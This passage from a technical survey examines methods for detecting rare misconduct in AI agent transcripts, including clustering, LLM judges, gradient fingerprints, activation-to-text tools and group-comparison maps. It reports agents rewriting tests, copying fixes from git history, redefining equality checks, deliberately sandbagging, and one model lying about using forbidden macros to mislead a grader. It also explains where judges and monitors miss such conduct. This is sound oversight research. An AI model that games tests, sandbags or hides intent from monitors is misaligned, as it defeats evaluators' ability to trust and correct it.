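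A strategy that appears may still not become a category. The second stage processes one batch of 30 at a time, and at 0.5% prevalence there is only about a 9% chance that at least one of ten batches contains two cases, so cases tend to arrive singly. The model can either give a single label its own category, which it must mark as thin, or set the label aside. The published algorithm passes on each batch's categories, relationships and overall notes, so a label set aside in one batch may not be available to compare with a similar one in a later batch.

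Even if the single case gets its own category, the manager tends to merge categories and may fold it into another. One category in the software engineering codebook, "edit application errors", grew from nine supporting members to 84 over ten versions as the manager merged ten other proposals into it, including edits to the wrong file, duplicated code and changes that broke the syntax. Each merger was sensible, since all of these are edits that went wrong. But if the open-coding stage described a rewritten test as an edit outside the intended scope, the manager could merge that too, and the codebook would then describe deliberate cheating as a mistake.

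Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with instructions that gave adding and merging equal weight. The codebook grew from 20 categories to 26, while the rate of additions hardly changed. They report a similarity of 0.957 between the two codebooks, higher than the 0.923 they typically get when they repeat a run with different transcripts. However, this measure compares each codebook's average embedding, and adding one category to 20 others moves the average only a twenty-first of the way towards the new one. A codebook could therefore lose its only category for cheating and still score as almost unchanged.

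As with the Good-Turing estimate, merging categories can make a codebook look more complete than it is. In one experiment, the system took the existing codebook into account when choosing which transcripts to read next. This produced fewer low-frequency categories and a coverage of about 0.99 on Chao1, a measure from ecology. Chao1 estimates the total number of types from the number observed, S, the number seen once, N₁, and the number seen twice, N₂:

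$$\hat{S}=S+\frac{N_1^2}{2N_2}$$

Suppose a codebook has 20 categories, four of which appeared once and two twice. The formula estimates that four more remain unseen, so the estimated coverage is 20/24, or 83%. If the manager merges three of the four single cases into large categories, 17 categories remain, one of which appeared once and two twice. The estimated coverage rises to 99%, although nobody has read any more transcripts.

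The outcome labels are another problem. AutoTraceGT records whether a category occurs in failed or successful runs, and its last stage explains why runs fail. A run in which the agent rewrites the tests counts as successful, so even if that trick got its own category, the analysis could present it as something that successful runs do.

People who build categories by hand also find that saturation depends on the level of detail. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed a taxonomy from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in research papers. It has ten broad actions, such as planning and retrieval, 46 narrower ones and 120 specific ones. When they applied it to descriptions they had set aside, they found no new broad actions and only minor variations at the middle level. They did not expect full saturation at the most specific level, which would have to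 distinguish repairing a test from rewriting it to accept anything.

### Keeping only what recurs

Several other systems from 2026 also start with free-form descriptions and reduce them to a short list of categories. They differ in how many transcripts they process and in their rules for keeping a category, so they lose rare strategies at different points.

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at ByteDance and the University of Illinois at Chicago, built *TraceDance*, which turns bad behaviour in real agent sessions into test cases for other models. They collected 252,557 sessions and reserved 20,000 for discovering what can go wrong. A fast, cheap model extracted possible misbehaviour with supporting evidence, and a stronger model grouped equivalent findings. The researchers then kept families of behaviour that recurred and that a program could locate from recorded events. Their evaluation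 covers 28 families, such as claiming that tests passed without running any.

The sample is large enough to include rare strategies, since a cheat with a prevalence of 0.2% would appear in about 40 of the 20,000 sessions. The method could still miss it if the cheap model failed to notice it, if the researchers considered it too infrequent, or if no program could find it. An edit to a test file leaves a clear trace in the record, but an invented explanation in the agent's final message may not. Min and colleagues exclude behaviour that can be found only if a model or a person inspects every session, because of the cost.

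Once someone has named a behaviour, TraceDance can look for much rarer cases. By default it needs only five confirmed examples for a benchmark, and it can search the 232,557 sessions outside the reserved set. Five cases in that many sessions is a prevalence of about 0.002%. A model can write the search program from a description of the behaviour. This worked for eight of nine behaviours outside the catalogue, though for five of them the model had to revise its first attempt.

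*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies differences in style between models, such as whether they ask questions before answering. Three people and three language models independently read 408 transcripts and made 716 proposals for dimensions on which agents differ. A model merged these into 29 dimensions, and the researchers reduced them to 23 by merging some further and removing those whose differences didn't recur across tasks.

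That is reasonable for describing a model's general habits, but it would remove a trick that appeared in a single run, which here is a prevalence of about 0.25%. One of the measures Song and colleagues use to compare taxonomies, normalised entropy, also disfavours rare behaviour. It is 1 if transcripts are spread evenly over a dimension's labels and 0 if they all have the same label. Their taxonomy averages 0.653. In the running example, a dimension with the labels "cheated" and "did not cheat" would score about 0.02, even if every label were correct.

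A rare behaviour can stay in a taxonomy as one label on a broader dimension, though. AgentHabit has a dimension for how an agent checks its first result, and one of its labels is for claiming a check without showing it. Google's Gemma 4 31B received this label only 2.2% of the time. The dimension stays in the taxonomy because agents differ in how they check their work, so the rare label stays too. Someone searching for cheating could similarly ask how each agent got its tests to pass and keep every distinct answer, even if it appeared in only one run.

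Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, clustered descriptions of 18,240 transcripts of coding agents doing scientific tasks. A judge described each run in free text on six dimensions, including how the run ended and how the agent checked its work. When describing how the run ended, the judge had to consider whether the result looked gamed, for example because the agent had copied the answers or exploited a loophole in the metric. The researchers embedded the descriptions and clustered them with HDBSCAN. The judge then wrote a label for each cluster and merged the labels into at most eight categories per dimension.

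No dimension reached the limit of eight, so the limit removed nothing. A more worrying step came earlier, when the researchers added every description that HDBSCAN had left as noise to the most similar cluster. This gave every run a category, but it removed the separate group of unusual runs that someone might have wanted to read. The judge wrote each label from a representative sample of the cluster, so a few added noise descriptions probably would not have affected the label. The final merger combined labels that were nearly identical or too specific.

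The same study shows that a simple rule can find some behaviours. In 4,800 of the runs, agents could use a tool that scored their current answer against the correct solution. The tool was meant for checking, but an agent could keep adjusting its answer until the score rose. Wiedmann and colleagues flagged a run if it used the tool at least five times and at least half of the repeat checks followed only file edits, with no code run in between. The rule flagged 210 runs (4.4%), which used the tool up to 111 times each. The researchers had anticipated this behaviour and found it with the rule, not the taxonomy, even though it is 22 times as common as the cheating in the running example.

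### The cost of a judge's mistakes

All these methods rely on a model to decide what is worth writing down, and it will describe some honest runs as misconduct. Let p be the prevalence, r the judge's recall and f its false positive rate. The number of false alarms for each true hit is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{rp}$$

At 1% prevalence, a judge with 85% recall and a 5% false positive rate, close to what METR measured for its best judges of reward hacking, would raise about six false alarms for each true hit. Of 10,000 transcripts, 100 would contain cheating. The judge would catch 85 of those and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900.

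| Prevalence | Cheats in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | False alarms per true hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 850 | 450 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 85 | 495 | 5.8 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 17 | 499 | 29 |
| 0.05% | 5 | about 4 | about 500 | 118 |

Better recall doesn't help much. At 1% prevalence, even a judge that caught every cheat would raise about five false alarms per true hit if its false positive rate stayed at 5%. With recall still at 85%, getting down to one false alarm per true hit would require a false positive rate of about 0.9%, or about 0.17% at 0.2% prevalence.

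TraceDance reduces the problem by first using a program to select sessions, then showing the judge only those. Suppose such a program selects 500 of the 10,000 transcripts in the running example, including 18 of the 20 cheats. If the judge were as accurate on these as on the full set, it would catch about 15 cheats and raise 24 false alarms, or 1.6 for each cheat caught. It would probably be less accurate, because the honest transcripts the program selects are the ones that look most like cheating. Even after both steps, when two human annotators checked a sample of 100 test cases from Min and colleagues' system, they both confirmed the requested behaviour in only 84%.

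A second judge can also review the first one's hits, as in Transluce's study of coding sessions. This helps if the two judges make different mistakes. If both flag any edit to a test file as suspicious, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

### Sorting the hits

At 1% prevalence, the judge in the table leaves 580 transcripts to read, which would take about 48 hours at five minutes each. Clustering them could help, but neither Transluce's guide nor Sheahan's study reports a test of whether clustering lets readers sort hits faster or more accurately, so the likely benefit has to be estimated from the numbers.

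The hits are easier to cluster than the full collection. By the earlier k-means arithmetic, separating 100 similar cheats from 9,900 other transcripts beats an even split only if the cheats are about five times as far from the rest as the two halves are from each other. With 85 cheats among 580 hits, 1.4 times is enough. For the 20 cheats in the running example, the required ratio falls from 11.2 to 2.8. Both calculations assume that the cheats all use much the same trick.

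Clustering may be most useful for dismissing false alarms in bulk. Judges tend to repeat their mistakes, so many of the 495 false alarms may have the same cause. Suppose 300 of them are honest repairs of outdated tests and land in one cluster, together with ten cheats whose descriptions sound similar. A reader who opens ten of these transcripts at random has about a 72% chance of finding only honest repairs. If the reader then dismisses the whole cluster, 270 hits remain, of which 75 are cheats. This cuts the work by about half and raises the share of cheats from 15% to 28%, but loses ten of the 85 cheats that the judge caught.

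Mixed clusters like this are likely because the algorithm compares the judge's descriptions rather than the runs. When the judge mistakes an honest repair for cheating, it may write that the agent changed the tests to make them pass, which is also how it would describe a real cheat. More detail in the description, such as what the tests required before and after the edit, could separate the two. Docent's links to the relevant passages may save more time than the clusters do, since a reader can check one edit in much less than five minutes.

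Clustering the hits can't recover the 15 cheats that the judge missed, which may not be a random sample. A judge that treats copying a fix from a project's git history as routine, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the test by Zhong and colleagues, could miss every run that uses this trick. If all 15 missed cheats out of 100 use it, the judge's recall is still 85%, but the strategy is missing from the clusters.

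## Behaviour that leaves little trace in the actions

A rewritten test is visible in the transcript, even if a judge overlooks it. Deliberate failure can be harder to catch, because a sandbagging agent may do nothing that an honest agent wouldn't also do. METR released its MALT collection in October 2025 partly to test judges on both problems. MALT has 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 tasks, mostly in software and AI research.

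METR found 103 natural cases of reward hacking in its existing runs. It also looked for natural sandbagging and found none. The closest cases were 32 runs in which an agent gave up with plenty of resources left. One agent stopped after using half of its tokens on a task that other models had completed, though this could have an innocent explanation.

METR therefore had to instruct a model to sandbag. It told Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, to sabotage the task, refuse under a pretext or imitate a weaker model, and to avoid getting caught. MALT has 1,505 of these prompted runs. In one, the model has to decode a password by combining each character with its position. In its reasoning, the model proposes "a subtle mistake", such as counting the positions from the wrong number. The model had originally written that it was "supposed to" sabotage the task, so METR had a second model change this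 to "want to".

### What judges lose without the reasoning

METR's best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging at a 5% false positive rate. These judges could read the agent's reasoning wherever MALT includes it. When METR hid the reasoning, the judges were about as good at spotting reward hacking but worse at spotting sandbagging. According to METR, this is because an attempted reward hack has to show up in the agent's code or commands, while some sandbagging shows up only in its reasoning.

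The evidence for this contrast is fairly weak, because few of the reward-hacking runs have visible reasoning and METR describes the drop for sandbagging as slight. But the drop may be small because the prompted sabotage is often obvious, and a more careful saboteur would leave less for a judge to find.

METR also had a model rewrite the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer, full of digressions or in a mix of languages. The judges did about as well as before, but the rewriting kept the incriminating content, so this result is less reassuring than it sounds. A sample of vague reasoning that METR gave the rewriting model to imitate still contains the words "definitely should sabotage".

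Clustering by actions has the same weakness as a judge who can't see the reasoning. Suppose 20 of the 4,000 failed runs in the running example are deliberate failures, and ten of those fail because the agent counted from the wrong number. If 100 honest failures have the same error, a good clustering of the actions would put all 110 together. The odds that a run in this cluster is deliberate are

$$\frac{P(\text{deliberate}\mid\text{actions})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{actions})}=\frac{20}{3{,}980}\times\frac{10/20}{100/3{,}980}=\frac{10}{100}$$

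The first fraction is the odds that a failure is deliberate, before anyone looks at the actions. The second is how many times more common this error is in deliberate failures than in honest ones, here about 20. Deliberate failures would make up 9% of the cluster, compared with 0.5% of all failures, which is a useful gain. But nothing in the actions distinguishes the ten deliberate failures from the 100 honest ones. If honest agents made the error as often as saboteurs, the second fraction would be 1, and deliberate failures would be no more common in the cluster than among all failures.

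Descriptions of the reasoning could separate them, since only ten would mention a planned mistake. This works only if the reasoning is available, as it is for 4,426 of MALT's transcripts, and if the model writes its plan down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives reasons to expect models to write down their plans less often in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

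### Gradient fingerprints

Another option is to group runs by what happens inside the model, as SpRAy did with heatmaps for image classifiers. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, from April 2026, introduced a way to do this for a language model's written answers. It uses gradients, which training uses to determine how each of a model's parameters should change to make a given text more likely. The researchers hypothesize that two answers can read alike but have different gradients if the model arrived at them in different ways.

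For an answer y to a prompt x, the method first computes how improbable the model finds the answer, token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}(y\mid x)=-\sum_t\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The full gradient of this quantity has one number for every parameter, which is far too many to handle. The researchers therefore choose the five layers that change the model's internal activity most, compared with the layer before. They attach small sets of extra parameters, called adapters, to these layers and compute the gradient g for the adapters only. A fixed random matrix M then shortens g to 1,024 numbers, and dividing by the length gives the fingerprint:

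$$F=\frac{Mg}{\lVert Mg\rVert}$$

Random projection roughly preserves the angles between gradients, so answers with similar gradients still have similar fingerprints.

K-means divides the fingerprints into two groups, and GPT-5.3 labels the 16 answers closest to each centre without being told what the loophole is. The group with the larger share of honest answers becomes the honest group, and the other becomes the hacking group. Each answer then gets a score based on its squared distances to the two centres, d₊ for the honest group and d₋ for the hacking group:

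$$S=\frac{e^{-d_-}}{e^{-d_+}+e^{-d_-}}$$

A score near 1 would mean that the answer is much closer to the hacking group.

The researchers tested this on mathematics, programming and logic. In the mathematics task, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The model could copy the answer and write a plausible derivation around it. To identify hacks, the researchers replaced that number with a wrong answer. If the model then got the problem wrong, its earlier success counted as a hack. The programming task had a similar leak. In the multiple-choice logic task, GPT-5 looked for responses that paired a correct answer with faulty reasoning.

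The fingerprints had an F1 of around 80% on logic and programming. A language model that judged the text alone scored about 40% on logic and 10% on programming. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the model can already give the right answer, scored about 60% on both. For mathematics, the study also clustered the answers using text embeddings and the model's internal activity without gradients. The table gives the F1 at four points in training.

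| Training step | Gradient fingerprints | Internal activity | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The gradients clearly carry information that the wording doesn't, at least until step 20. The comparison with text judges is less convincing, because those judges were Qwen2.5 models with 72 or 32 billion parameters, while the fingerprint method used GPT-5.3 to name its groups. The researchers say that having GPT-5 judge every answer would have cost much more. That is a fair practical point, but it leaves open how well a stronger text judge would do.

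GPT-5.3 also overestimated how much of the honest group was honest. In the programming task, it judged at least 94% of its samples from that group to be honest, on average. The test with wrong hints put the share at between 55% and 59%, compared with about 9% in the hacking group. So the two groups had the right names, but the honest group still contained many hacks.

### Two groups and a prevalence of 0.2%

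Splitting answers into two groups works best when both kinds of answer are common. By step 20 of the mathematics training, about 92% of the answers were hacks, and the F1 fell to 0.16. The researchers attribute this to clustering's tendency to form groups of similar size. The 0.16 probably measures how well the method found the honest answers, because calling every answer a hack would have given an F1 of 0.96 for hacks. If so, the method did poorly at finding a group that made up 8% of the answers, which is 40 times as common as cheating is in the running example.

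The problem is much worse when only 0.2% of runs cheat. By the earlier k-means calculation, separating 20 cheating runs from the other 9,980 is a better split than dividing the runs into two equal halves only if the averages of the first two groups are more than 11.2 times as far apart as those of the halves. Every fingerprint has a length of 1, so no two averages can be more than 2 apart. Even at that distance, the halves would have to be less than 0.18 apart, which would require the honest runs to be nearly identical.

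The naming step would make things worse, because it always labels one group as the hacking group. Suppose k-means splits the runs into two halves and all 20 cheats land in the same one. A random sample of 16 from that half has a 94% chance of containing no cheats, and the 16 runs nearest the centre are probably even more ordinary. GPT-5.3 would compare two honest samples and label the half whose sample looked slightly worse. Even if it chose the right half, the method would flag 5,000 runs to catch 20 cheats.

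Asking for more groups gives a rare strategy a better chance of being separated, but it reduced accuracy here. With k-means set to four groups instead of two, the F1 on mathematics at step 10 fell from 0.75 to 0.63. The method may be more useful after something else has removed most of the honest runs. If 18 of the 60 remaining suspicious runs are cheats, then for k-means to separate them, they need to be only about 1.1 times as far from the other runs as the two halves of an even split are from each other.

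Computing gradients also requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't do it for a closed model. The study reports about 2.8 minutes per answer, so 10,000 answers would take about 470 hours on one machine. The answers were at most about 3,000 tokens long, much shorter than many agent transcripts.

The fingerprints did help clean training data in which hacks were common. The researchers took a partly corrupted model with 30.5% real accuracy on mathematics and trained it further on answers that the method classified as honest. Accuracy rose to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% when they trained it on randomly chosen correct answers. A model trained without the loophole reached 48.4%.

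### Following features through a Diplomacy run

A fingerprint describes a whole answer but doesn't show what makes it unusual. Sparse autoencoders are meant to be easier to interpret. They start with an activation, the list of numbers x that represents a model's internal state at one token, and convert it into a much longer list z:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b so that, for any token, only a few entries of z are above zero but x can still be reconstructed from them. Each entry of z is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as royal titles or a change of language.

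In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used features to study how a model changed as it learned Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and often betray one another. They trained Qwen3-235B-A22B in two runs of 25 steps, which produced 6,400 transcripts. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained, plus smaller bonuses, including 0.02 points for each message it sent during the movement phases.

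The features came from a different model, Google's Gemma 3, which read the finished transcripts, so the method can be used on any model's transcripts, including those of closed models. But the features describe the text as Gemma represents it, so they can't reveal a plan that doesn't show in the player's words or actions.

The main analysis covered 900 transcripts from the successful run. For each of 262,000 features, the researchers measured how active it was in the player's own output and whether this activity rose or fell over training. A language model then explained each promising feature and rated how interesting it was from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped features rated below 3 and asked a language model to group the others by meaning. One group combined four features related to role-play about Napoleon, empire and royal titles, which the player adopted increasingly as training went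 on.

One feature tracked the player's habit of sending duplicate messages, which was reward hacking because each copy earned 0.02 points. While reading transcripts to investigate this habit, the researchers noticed that the player had also begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A second feature tracked the diary entries, and a text search confirmed that both habits became more frequent late in training. The researchers think the rewarded habit had spread to a similar action. A search for ways to gain points could easily have missed the diary entries, although here, too, someone had to read transcripts to notice them.

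Features also gave an early sign that the other run was going wrong. The two runs had similar rewards until step 9, but a feature for correctly ending a phase of the game began to differ between them at step 6. The failing run never learned to use the command for ending a phase.

All of these behaviours were common or became so. Ranking features by their trend over training favours such behaviours, and a strategy with a constant prevalence of 0.2% would show no trend. Even a strategy that appeared only at the end would be hard to notice. At 0.2%, about two of the 900 transcripts would contain it, and if both came from the last step, the correlation between the behaviour and the training step would be only about 0.08.

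### Whether people could use the features

Yan and colleagues asked three developers of the Diplomacy environment to rate 54 hypotheses about how the player had changed. Each hypothesis came from a single feature, a group of features, or a language model that had read summaries of the transcripts. The developers judged whether each was worth exploring and easy to apply to new examples.

The researchers then tested whether the hypotheses helped someone tell which of two short excerpts came from later in training. They tried this first with language models as judges and then with 32 volunteers.

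| Source of hypotheses | Worth exploring | Easy to apply | Significantly helped model judges | Raised volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Groups of features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 | not tested |

Although the developers liked the hypotheses from the summaries best, these helped the volunteers least, partly because the excerpts were only 250 tokens long and the summaries tend to describe strategy over a whole game. The volunteers gave 277 answers about 18 hypotheses, or about 15 per hypothesis, so the result for any one of them is rough.

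Some hypotheses lowered the volunteers' accuracy. One about negotiating in foreign languages lowered it by 28 percentage points, and several of the excerpt pairs they saw contained no foreign language. Rarity is a problem even after someone has found and correctly described the behaviour, because ordinary passages may mislead a reader who expects to see it. The model judges had an easier task because the researchers chose one excerpt in each pair from passages where the behaviour was present.

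### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences instead of using a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained them on several Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Unlike the features in the Diplomacy study, these descriptions come from the activations of the model being investigated.

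The method uses two modified copies of that model. The first receives an activation h and writes a description z of it. The second, R, reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

The descriptions eventually captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. This formula does not require z to be readable, and some early versions drifted into garbled text. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5.

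Anthropic used the tool when auditing new models before release. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, though nobody had asked about it, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

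Another case is closer to sandbagging because it concerns hidden intent. Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, but none of this appeared in the model's written output. A person could have found the macro by reading the script, but the script alone wouldn't show whether the false line was a mistake or deliberate. Similarly, when an agent counts from the wrong number, its actions don't show whether it meant to.

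The descriptions also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 often suspected a test without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of a test. More than 5% of transcripts were test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or altered the model's internal activity. However, they don't treat the percentages as calibrated.

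### Errors and cost

The descriptions contain many false statements. When the researchers checked claims about the text the model had been reading, broad themes were right more often than specific details. For example, one description named a particular Korean chronicle, but the text discussed Korean historical records without mentioning that one. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Nobody can check claims about the model's thoughts in the same way, so the researchers use the tool to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

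Sampling can also miss the relevant passage. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's own writing did, because few of the 50 sampled tokens came from the passage where it wrote that it suspected a test. If a model writes 5,000 tokens and its intention to fail is legible at 50 of them, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss all of those about 60% of the time.

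Reading every token instead would take too much compute, because each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover all of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. In the running example, even 50 descriptions for each of the 4,000 failed runs would take 100 million tokens.

The researchers point out that software could cluster the descriptions, but they report no test of this. Clustering would probably have trouble separating conduct from topic again. Much of each description concerns the text's subject, its style and what is likely to come next, so an embedding might group activations by task. A clustering pipeline would first have to extract anything about goals, graders or deception, and this step would keep the false statements along with the true ones.

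According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Probes, which are usually simple classifiers trained on activations from labelled examples, take less compute. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. A probe can check every run for a known behaviour, but someone has to name that behaviour and collect examples first.

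### Sandbagging that nobody asked for

None of the studies covered here reports finding an unsuspected sandbagging strategy by clustering alone. The best-documented cases are in MALT, and they came from models instructed to sandbag. The fingerprint study tested only reward hacking. A model's gradients or activations may differ between a deliberate error and an honest one even when the code is identical, but testing this would require realistic examples of both, and METR has no natural examples of serious sandbagging.

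METR warns that a sophisticated saboteur could look just like a weaker model, and that reading any single transcript may not be enough to catch it. It suggests looking for odd patterns in performance across tasks and evaluations. For example, if an agent normally passes a task nine times out of ten, a single failure means very little, but ten failures in a row, all when the prompt mentions a safety test, would be hard to explain by chance, even if every transcript looked like an honest attempt.

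## Comparing groups of agents to expose distinctive conduct, 2026

An action that looks ordinary by itself can look strange next to what other agents do. Claude Opus 4.6, the judge, understandably called the git-history exploit routine until Zhong and colleagues described it. Programmers often run "git log", which lists past changes, and the judge's input contained one command from one run, with nothing to show that this agent used such commands more than other agents on the same benchmark.

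Hodoscope, a tool that Zhong and colleagues described in April 2026, looks for conduct that is more common in one group of runs than in others, rather than conduct that is rare overall. The groups can be different models on the same benchmark, or one model on two versions of a task. The assumption is that misconduct is seldom spread evenly across groups. A new model may have learned tricks that older models never use, and a loophole in one benchmark changes how agents behave there but not elsewhere. Docent searches for behaviour that someone has described, whereas Hodoscope is meant to be used earlier, before anyone knows what behaviour to search for.

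### A map of actions

Hodoscope first splits every transcript into actions. A language model, GPT-5.2 by default, then summarises each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why. The model is instructed to leave out the names of files, libraries and functions, and to describe failed actions as failures. If one agent reads 20 lines of a web framework and another reads 20 lines of an algebra package, both actions should be summarised roughly as reading part of a source file to inspect the surrounding logic. Zhong and colleagues tuned the prompt on 19 hand-picked actions, none of which involved cheating.

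The summaries therefore describe conduct instead of topic, and a single edit to a test file can't get lost in the summary of a long run. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, so the 500,000 actions in the running example would cost about $1,500.

The software then embeds the summaries and uses t-SNE to place them on a two-dimensional map. A group with many more actions than the others would dominate the map, so the software temporarily adds slightly shifted copies of the smaller groups' actions until all the groups are the same size.

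The next step uses only the original actions. For each group g, the software places a small bell-shaped hill on every action and averages the hills, which gives a smooth density f̂ that is high where the group has many actions. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups. With K groups, the gap at a point p on the map is

$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

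The map is red where the gap is positive, meaning the group acts this way more than the others do, and blue where the gap is negative. A reader clicks points in the red areas to see the original actions.

Suppose the actions of three models fall into three areas of equal size on the map, and we take a model's density in each area to be the share of its actions that fall there.

| | Reading files | Running tests | Git history |
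|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Model C | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Average of B and C | 57.5% | 41.5% | 1% |
| Gap for A, in percentage points | −7.5 | −1.5 | +9 |

Git history is the smallest of model A's three areas, but it is the only red one.

Hodoscope can also produce a ranked reading list. It starts with the action that has the largest gap, then repeatedly adds the action with the highest score:

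$$\text{score}(i)=w(\Delta_g(x_i))\cdot\min_{j\in S}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

Here S is the set of actions already on the list, so the second factor is the distance from action i to the nearest of them. The weight w rescales the gaps so that the largest positive gap becomes 1, a gap of zero becomes 0.1 and the most negative gap becomes 0. In the example, the weights are 1 for git history, 0.08 for running tests and 0 for reading files.

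The list for model A therefore starts with a git-history action. Suppose another git-history action is 0.2 away from it and a test run is 2 away. Their scores are 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 and 0.08 × 2 = 0.16, so the second git-history action comes next. If every remaining git-history action is then within 0.1 of one on the list, none can score above 0.1, and the test run comes third. The distance factor keeps the list from filling with near-copies of one action.

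### A new flaw in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark that removes most of the code from a real software project and has an agent write it again. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, explains that the original setup copied each project with its full git history, so an agent could look up the removed code and paste it back.

Zhong and colleagues compared 940 actions by MiniMax-M2.5 with 17,563 actions by 14 other models. A map of these actions showed a cluster of git-history commands for MiniMax-M2.5, which followed a pattern of browsing the history, finding the original code and copying it. OpenHands, which publishes the model rankings and the transcripts, then switched to copies of the projects without their history and reran the benchmark.

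| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

All ten scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that there were 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 solved eight tasks in the first run and three in the second, while each of the other models solved two fewer in the second run. A drop of two could partly be bad luck, so the evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger than against the others. Its runtime also nearly quadrupled, as one would expect if it had been copying and then had to write code.

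Neubig takes the smaller drops as a sign that the other models also used the history to some degree. If so, the cluster was visible because MiniMax-M2.5 used the history more than most.

This is the best result for the method, because nobody involved had known about the flaw. Someone could also have checked it independently by closing the loophole and seeing whether the scores fell.

### Two known exploits

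The second test used tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks from existing benchmarks and uses a model to change the tests so that they contradict the instructions. In "one-off" tasks, one expected value is wrong, while in "conflicting" tasks, the tests require two different results for the same input. The instructions tell agents to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so any pass is a violation. The set based on SWE-bench has 349 tasks of each kind.

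OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. The study sorts the cheats into four strategies:

- editing the tests
- recognising the test's input and returning whatever it expects
- counting calls, or storing other hidden information, in order to give different answers to the same question
- redefining what "equal" means so that every comparison succeeds

As judges, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% of the cheats on the SWE-bench version and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Judges caught 86% to 89% on a simpler set of single-file problems. In one missed case, the task was to make a database tool use new setting names in place of outdated ones, but the altered test required the outdated name to take precedence. The agent wrote code to satisfy the test and called this backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation.

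For Hodoscope, Zhong and colleagues compared about 26,000 actions by GPT-5 on the impossible tasks with about 7,000 on the original ones. They found separate clusters for edited tests, special cases and hidden state.

The third test concerned IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose first SWE-bench evaluation used outdated software images that contained later versions of each project, including the fixes. The researchers compared about 4,000 of the model's actions with about 8,000 by o3, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek. Only 79 of IQuest-Coder-V1's actions (2.0%) involved "git log", but they formed a prominent cluster.

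The researchers report that each of the three searches took less than ten minutes and required opening at most 12 actions. However, they were the only readers, and two of them had built ImpossibleBench, so they knew what its cheats looked like. Someone unfamiliar with these exploits might read the same actions and see nothing wrong.

### How soon the first case appears

To measure the method without relying on a reader's skill, Zhong and colleagues wrote a fixed rule for each test that marks certain actions as misconduct. The rules mark edits to test files on ImpossibleBench and git-history commands on the other two tests. They then counted how far down the reading list the first marked action appeared. Each figure is an average over ten runs, each using a random half of the actions.

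| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Spread only, no densities | 11 | 149 | 40 |
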